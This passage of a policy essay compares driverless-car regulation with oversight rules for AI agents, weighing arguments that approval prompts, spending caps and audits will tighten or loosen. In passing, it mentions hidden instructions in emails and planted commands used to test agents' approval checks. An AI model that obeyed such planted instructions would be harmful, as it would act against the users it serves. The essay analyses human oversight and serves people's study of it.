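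Congress has been slower. In early 2026 a House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers of driverless cars to prepare evidence that the cars are safe and would let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 cars a year from some federal standards, up from 2,500. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) covers a narrower bill, introduced in July, to stop driverless taxis from obstructing emergency crews. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The Trump administration is also working on new safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

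### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator was looking at a phone.

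Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber kept its automated cars off all public roads for nine months. It sold its automated-driving business in 2020. The system's safety had depended on one operator watching for hours while little happened. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis with no human driver who could be blamed for a crash. In October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state said this was partly because Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the taxi dragged her. Cruise disputed this at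 first, but later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

Each incident brought quick action against one company without ending automated driving. After Cruise lost its California permits, Waymo kept its own and continued to expand. The suspension, which punished Cruise's lack of candour as well as the crash, worked because the company needed the state's permission to operate. No state could have stopped Tesla's supervised cars as easily, because their private owners already had driving licences.

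### Who pays after a crash

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was using Autopilot and had bent down to find a dropped phone, with a foot on the accelerator. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, making it liable for about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in early 2026.

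The jury still blamed the driver for two thirds of the harm, so the verdict doesn't make a manufacturer responsible for every inattentive driver. But it shows that a warning to keep watching the road may not protect a company whose design or marketing encourages drivers to stop watching. Most of the money was meant to punish and deter, so the total is a poor guide to what a company would pay for an ordinary crash.

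Britain assigned responsibility before driverless cars became common there. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every car that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who isn't criminally liable for offences such as speeding while the car is driving itself. That person must still respond if the car signals them to take over. The safety standard refers to "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary assistance system is self-driving. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The government planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well these rules work.

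The best insurance evidence concerns Waymo, which has carried passengers in driverless cars since 2020. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Their human benchmark, adjusted for where Waymo drives, came from the reinsurer Swiss Re and covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injuries. It had nine and two, reductions of 88% and 92%. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

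Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study, so neither company was disinterested, although Waymo has less influence over claims than over its own crash descriptions. Two injury claims is also a very small sample. If such claims occur at random, the long-run average for that many miles could be as high as about seven, at 95% confidence. Seven instead of 26 would still be a reduction of about 73%.

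IIHS researchers, who don't share Waymo's commercial interest, reached a similar conclusion. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes involving driverless cars and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers relied on Waymo for part of the mileage data and judged each report by hand. They limited the result to the driverless cars they studied, so a company selling supervised driving can't cite it as evidence that its own system is safe. IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

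### Two different results

The looser position prevailed on whether to release cars that drivers must supervise. Tesla put the technology in millions of cars before regulators judged its safeguards, and other carmakers now sell hands-free systems that also depend on a watching driver. Good evidence supported Google's doubts about human attention, but those doubts didn't keep supervised systems off the market. The stricter position has since had more influence on how drivers are monitored, through binding rules in Europe and mostly through recalls, ratings and lawsuits in the United States. Even with stricter monitoring, drivers can still fail to notice what the car has missed.

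Voluntary rules do better when they don't ask drivers to do more. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 carmakers have kept a promise to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The brakes act only in an emergency, while an attention monitor may interrupt a driver several times an hour.

Passengers in driverless cars don't have to supervise the driving, and the rules apply to the company instead. In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires a system for managing safety and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car isn't unreasonably dangerous (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Waymo's staff still help remotely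 by answering a car's queries in uncertain situations, but the car keeps driving itself.

Some states regulate driverless companies more strictly than others. California requires separate permits for testing and for carrying passengers, while Texas required little until a 2025 law made state authorisation mandatory. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified them, including whether it had treated some federal standards as not applying (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). CBT News reported in November that NHTSA was also checking a software fix meant to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses, because most of the incidents came after the fix.

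Driverless companies therefore won the right to remove the driver only by taking on most of the driver's responsibility. Waymo's good record probably helped it keep permission to operate. But Waymo expanded slowly, through mapped cities, so its record is a poor guide to how a company that expanded faster would do.

### How far the comparison reaches

A car crash leaves damage, a police report and often an injured person who can sue, so regulators could count crashes and Di Lillo and colleagues could count claims. If an agent slightly overpays every invoice, people may not notice, and there may be nothing to count. Incidents will therefore probably lead to stricter rules more slowly for agents than for cars, except when the harm is as public as the break-in at Hugging Face.

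States can also license cars by place. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes states doing this for driverless trucks amid public resistance and lawsuits. A developer can't easily confine an agent to Phoenix for two years, because the same software works for customers everywhere at once. It could instead limit the agent by task, for example by letting it pay only one supplier at first.

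Cars also change slowly. The average American car is more than 12 years old, and no software update can add an eye-tracking camera to a car built without one. Software can change much faster, as Tesla's recall and Claude Code's new default showed. A stricter default for agents could spread just as quickly. So could a looser one, before anyone had collected the years of evidence that regulators had on Autopilot.

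The largest difference between automated cars and agents may favour stricter approval for agents. A car on a motorway can't wait for its driver to think, and a sudden stop can itself cause a crash. The shop's agent can usually hold a payment until the owner has checked the account number, though the invoice may then be paid late.

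## The arguments that stricter or looser rules will win

Cloud security and automated driving each ended up with strict rules in some areas and loose ones in others, so neither is enough to predict what will happen with agents. There are reasonable arguments for expecting either strict or loose rules to spread.

The argument for stricter rules has four premises:

1. Some large customers or governments will insist on strict oversight.
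2. One product is cheaper to sell than two versions, so companies will give everyone the strict version.
3. Courts can find a whole industry's usual practice careless, so a company can't excuse a loose rule by saying that its rivals had the same one.
4. Strict companies gain when a rule raises their rivals' costs, so they will push to make their own practice compulsory.

Pressure from customers who want strict rules spreads those rules to everyone else only if selling a single product is also cheaper than maintaining separate versions. Lawsuits alone could spread a strict rule, and so could rivalry alone.

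### Strict customers

California has long set stricter emission rules for cars than most of the United States. A carmaker that sells there has to meet those rules, and may find it cheaper to build all its cars to the same standard. Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, called this the *California effect*. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, described a global version, the *Brussels effect*, in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide although no other government requires it. Dow Chemical, for example, made all its production comply with the EU's chemicals law.

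Bradford argues that this happens only when the government has a large market, can enforce its rules and prefers strict ones. Its customers must also be unable to move away easily, and companies must find it hard or expensive to treat different markets differently. American carmakers largely ignored a European law on recyclable car parts because they sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers adapted.

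The evidence for the California effect is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders* found evidence consistent with developing countries tightening their emission standards when they export cars to stricter countries. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking*, studied industry spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at most a minor influence. Both results can be right, because a car has to meet the rules wherever it is sold, while a factory only has to meet local rules.

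Some customers want strict rules for agents. Banks want to know who can stop an agent, and European employers will need effective human oversight of agents that screen job applicants, but that duty doesn't apply until December 2027. A very large buyer may also want looser rules, as the Pentagon did on forbidden uses. Still, few buyers want less control over their own money and records. The GSA's final clause, for instance, makes vendors report any change that weakens a model's safeguards. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that buyers will want strict rules on logs, tests and stop buttons, but much less safe to assume the same for forbidden uses.

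### When one strict version pays

Whether other customers also get the strict version depends on what a second version would cost. Suppose a share *s* of a company's yearly revenue *R* comes from buyers who insist on a control, such as a person's approval of every payment. The control costs *k* per dollar of revenue, and the company's profit margin before that cost is *m*. If the company gave everyone the control, a share *d* of the other buyers would leave. Keeping two versions costs an extra *F* a year.

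With two versions, the company's profit is

*sR*(*m* − *k*) + (1 − *s*)*Rm* − *F*.

With one strict version, it is

*sR*(*m* − *k*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*R*(*m* − *k*).

The profit from strict buyers is the same either way, so only the other buyers matter. One strict version pays when

*F* > (1 − *s*)*R*[*k* + *d*(*m* − *k*)].

Inside the square brackets, *k* is the cost of giving the control to people who didn't ask for it, and *d*(*m* − *k*) is the profit lost when some of them leave.

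Let revenue be $1,000 million, with 40% from strict buyers. The control costs one cent per dollar of revenue, the margin is 50%, and 5% of the other buyers would leave. The threshold is then

600 × [0.01 + 0.05 × 0.49] = 20.7.

In this example, the company should sell only the strict version if keeping two versions would cost more than $20.7 million a year. Most of that sum, $14.7 million, is profit lost when annoyed customers leave, and the other $6 million is the cost of the control itself.

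The threshold falls to $6.9 million if strict buyers supply 80% of revenue, so a larger strict market makes a single version more likely. If strict buyers supply less than about 6.6% of revenue and the company can't afford two versions, it does better by giving them up, much as the American carmakers did.

The result also changes if the strict version attracts at least 2.1% more of the other buyers. Selling only that version would then be more profitable than selling two, even if the second cost nothing. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) suggests that this could happen where buyers outside Europe treat compliance with EU rules as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's CE safety mark. An approval prompt is less likely to attract buyers, because customers notice the interruption every day but rarely, if ever,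 notice the losses it prevents.

### Why a settings switch weakens the effect

A company can often use a switch to offer both levels of oversight in one product. Claude Code already lets an administrator disable the automatic mode, so a bank can require manual approval while the shop owner keeps the faster default. If maintaining and testing the switch costs $1 million a year, *F* is far below the $20.7 million threshold, and strict customers get the oversight they want without changing the product for others.

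Siegmann and Anderljung argued in 2022 that companies are more likely to sell one version worldwide when compliance requires changes early in development, such as collecting new data or retraining a model. They thought companies might meet human oversight requirements with shallower changes made only for Europe. Tesla did something similar when it used a software update to restrict Autopilot only in Europe.

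A second version can even earn money, as when Microsoft charged extra for detailed security logs. Forbidding different uses for different customers also costs little if contracts set the rules, and Anthropic had a separate usage policy for the Pentagon. But *F* would be very large if a buyer demanded a differently trained model, because the company would have to train, test and update two models. Strict buyers are therefore more likely to change trained behavior in every customer's agent, such as how well it resists hidden instructions in an email, than how often it asks for approval.

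With the switch, the contest is over the default setting, which mostly affects customers who have no strong preference or don't know they have a choice. The bank has little reason to argue about the default, since it can choose its own setting. The shop owner would gain more from a strict default but has almost no bargaining power.

Strict buyers may still help the shop owner later, because once they have paid for a control, the company can turn it on for everyone without building anything new. Amazon offered its block on public storage buckets as an option for more than four years before making it the default for all new buckets. The change would have taken even longer if Amazon had first had to build the control.

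### Can a whole industry be careless?

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. A radio forecast had warned of worsening weather, but the crews' private radio sets weren't working. Four other tows had taken shelter, at least three of them after their masters received an earlier forecast. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs liable because with proper radios they would have received the warning.

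The tug owner argued that most tug operators hadn't adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in using a new device, and that courts decide what care requires. Later courts have treated an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young.

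*The T.J. Hooper* is weaker support for strict rules than Hand's famous phrase suggests. Hand found "no custom at all" about radios, because one company supplied them and others left it to their crews. A court would have to go further to condemn a practice that nearly every AI company followed, as the Washington court did.

It also matters that the radio was cheap, fairly reliable, and warned of dangers the crew couldn't learn about in any other way. A spending cap on the shop's agent fits that description well, but an approval prompt fits it badly, and a defendant could point out that people refused few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If courts follow Hand's reasoning, they should find it easier to require limits outside the model than to require approval of each action.

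A company that offers a safeguard but leaves customers to find it could still be held liable. The tug owner similarly relied on radio sets that the crew owned and nobody maintained. The Miami verdict against Tesla supports the comparison, because the jury held the company partly responsible even though it had told drivers to watch the road.

The shop owner may never get that far in court. AI companies' contracts usually limit what business customers can recover, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. These obstacles are good reason to doubt that customers' lawsuits will quickly produce strict defaults. They matter less when an agent harms someone who signed no contract, or when a state sues, as California did after the attack on Hugging Face.

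### Raising rivals' costs

A company may want a strict rule because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the company. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive rivals out. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. One example in the paper is a compulsory product standard that excludes competitors but costs the leading company almost nothing.

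The strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the large company's own average cost does. Suppose a monitoring rule costs a large AI company $3 per customer and its small rivals $9. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $4, the large company earns $1 more on each customer it keeps, but if the price rises by only $2, it earns $1 less. The price rises more when customers have no good substitute, so free open models would make the strategy less profitable.

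The fears that ACT, the app developers' association, and Cohere's chief executive expressed for smaller companies therefore have some basis. But if large companies mainly wanted to burden their rivals, they would probably have asked NIST for detailed compulsory rules. Wallsten and Lam found that trade associations instead wanted voluntary guidance and that most commenters preferred to extend existing frameworks. Salop and Scheffman's model also has one dominant company facing many small ones, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft compete with each other. A strict rule that raised their costs equally would give none of them an advantage over the others.

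The leading companies could still gain as a group. Salop and Scheffman note that higher costs can increase a whole industry's profits if new companies can't easily enter and customers keep buying when prices rise. The proposed Standards Authority would make such gains easier, because a few leaders could agree on a rule they can all afford. Profit is therefore a more plausible motive for supporting rules on testing and audits, where size helps, than rules on approval prompts, which cost a small developer little to add.

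### The argument for looser rules

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Buyers can see how fast an agent works but not how safe it is.
2. Certifiers compete for clients, so companies can choose an undemanding one.
3. Bodies that work by consensus settle on what most members already do.
4. Early default settings become hard to change.

The other three are more serious because buyers can't see how safe an agent is. If every shop owner could tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, companies with undemanding certificates or careless defaults would soon lose customers.

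### Speed is easier to see than safety

A shop owner learns on the first day whether an agent is fast. Suppose a fast agent makes a serious error in 1 of 2,000 payments, and a slower one in 1 of 10,000. If the shop makes 1,000 payments in a year and the errors are independent, the owner has about a 61% chance of seeing no serious error with the fast agent and a 90% chance with the slower one. Most owners using the fast agent would therefore see no serious error that year, even though its error rate is five times as high.

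Siegmann and Anderljung warn that some AI systems may be *credence goods*, products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. If an agent misreads a CV and the job applicant is rejected, the applicant and the employer may never find out. Sellers then have a reason to compete on price and speed, and companies that spend more on safety may lose customers even if their products are better.

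Large buyers are better informed than small ones. A bank can test an agent on thousands of fake invoices before letting it pay a real one, and an insurer can compare claims from many customers. Public ratings can help small buyers, and in Europe carmakers now earn better ratings for monitoring drivers. But agents change more often than cars, so a rating may go out of date within months. And a bank's private tests don't help small buyers if the bank responds by changing only its own settings.

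The early record of coding agents gives this premise some support. Codex and Claude Code both stopped asking for most approvals as they developed, and users notice the gain in speed immediately. But Anthropic's automated check also stopped far more of the planted commands than people did, so the change doesn't show that customers simply chose speed over safety.

### Choosing a friendly certifier

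A company that wants to persuade users of its product's quality can ask an outside certifier to approve it. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how companies choose a certifier. In the model, certifiers differ in how much they favour the company over users. The company picks a certifier, the certifier studies the product and gives its opinion, and users then decide whether to adopt the product.

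This gives the company a reason to choose a sympathetic certifier, but not one so sympathetic that users ignore its approval. An earlier version of the model, *A model of forum shopping, with special reference to standard setting organizations* (2004), adds that a company must concede more to users when it has fewer certifiers to choose from. More competition between certifiers can therefore weaken the demands on the company.

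Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that bodies friendlier to companies asked them for fewer concessions but tended to have higher-quality standards. One explanation is that a company with excellent technology doesn't need a strict certifier to persuade people to use it. On this view, AIUC-1 could attract good agents even though it treats human approval of sensitive actions as optional.

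That defence works less well for safety. The theory relies on users being sensible about what a certificate means, and the study covered standard-setting bodies in general, not audits of agents. A shop owner who sees a badge may not know that the certifier also sells insurance, or which version of the agent it tested. Microsoft hired and paid the assessors who reviewed its government cloud service, which adds a practical reason for concern. Texas law creates a similar temptation by allowing a choice of frameworks.

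A public agency could reduce the problem by assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. The companies might still pay the fees, but an auditor wouldn't lose the next job for giving a company a failing result.

### What most members will accept

Suppose eight companies have to agree on a payment limit above which an agent needs a person's approval. The lowest limits that six of them would accept are $50, $100, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000. The other two would reject any limit. If five votes are enough, the strictest limit that can pass is $5,000. If six votes are needed, it rises to $10,000, and if all eight are needed, no limit can pass.

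The more agreement a standards body requires, the more power its least willing members have to loosen the rules. The Model Context Protocol isn't set by a vote that requires broad agreement, but its text on human oversight is also loose, since it only recommends that a person be able to refuse the use of a tool.

This premise is weaker when the law already sets a requirement. The Europeans drafting a standard for high-risk systems can't decide that human oversight is unnecessary, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires it. The UN's driver-monitoring rules for assisted driving are another exception, and governments rather than carmakers voted on them.

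Yet even a law may not remove the advantage of waiting, as the postponement of the European duties showed. The drafters of a standard have more reason to agree if the law will take effect on schedule even if they haven't finished.

### Do early defaults lock in?

*Lock-in* occurs when an early choice survives because it has become too hard to change. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that companies can stay with an inferior standard if each is unsure whether others would follow it to a better one. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol, which could become hard to replace for this reason.

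An approval setting doesn't create the same dependence. The shop's bank can connect to an agent whether or not the agent asks the owner before each payment, so one company can change its default without waiting for the others. Coding agents are strong evidence against simple lock-in, where early defaults are hard to change. Codex and Claude Code both started with strict defaults, and both later loosened them.

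It may be harder to tighten a default than to loosen it. A user can turn off approval prompts in a moment, but a company that lets an agent work overnight may have arranged its staff and deadlines around that. If the vendor later restores the prompts, the agent could stop at 2 a.m. and wait until someone arrives at work. Snowflake had a similar difficulty with its customers' automated sign-ins.

Loose defaults probably become harder to tighten, but mainly where other work depends on them. A vendor can reduce the disruption by applying the strict setting only to new customers, as Amazon did with its storage buckets, or only to rare actions such as deleting a database. Spending caps are even easier to impose, since an agent can keep working overnight as long as it stays below the limit.

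### The "race to the top"

AI companies sometimes claim that competition will make safety rules stricter. Anthropic (2026) called this a "race to the top," in which companies have reasons to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them. It hoped to start one in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about the oversight of agents that do routine tasks such as paying invoices.

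Anthropic judged in February 2026 that the plan had partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies had added filters against biological weapons. Lawmakers later began to require companies to publish safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

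The companies may have written similar frameworks partly in response to the same political pressure, as well as by imitating each other. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a framework also costs much less than delaying a product, so companies' behavior when a promise becomes expensive is a better test than publication alone.

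In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in 2026, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company warns that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

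Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. But in giving this answer, Karnofsky concedes the main argument against a race to the top, that the leader may stop tightening its rules, or loosen them, when nobody follows.

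The new policy isn't looser in every respect, since it requires regular public risk reports and, in some circumstances, review by outside experts. The record therefore supports the limited claim that competitors may copy each other's disclosures and less burdensome safeguards. It is strong evidence against the broader claim that competition will preserve a burdensome restriction. The Pentagon dispute is also evidence against that claim, since OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the government cutting off Anthropic.

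A company that claims its rules will start a race to the top should also say what would prove it wrong. If it counts each rival's imitation as success and blames each retreat on the political climate, no evidence can refute the claim. Suppose OpenAI made its agents ask before every irreversible payment and didn't let customers turn the prompt off. The claim would gain support if Google and Anthropic did the same within a year, without a new law or a public disaster, and kept the rule after losing some sales. If they advertised agents that pay without asking, and OpenAI then dropped its rule to win customers back, the claim would be wrong about that rule.

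Copying the rule wouldn't be enough, because a prompt prevents little harm if people approve it without reading it. Similarly, joining Responsible Care didn't make chemical companies cut pollution faster than others. Outsiders would need to measure how many bad payments each company's agents make before and after the change.

Some of the companies seem to doubt that competition will be enough. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry practices developed alongside government oversight, partly to avoid a "race to the bottom". A shared rule could stop a careless company from winning customers by skipping an expensive safeguard, but only if leaving the agreement cost the company more than the safeguard did.
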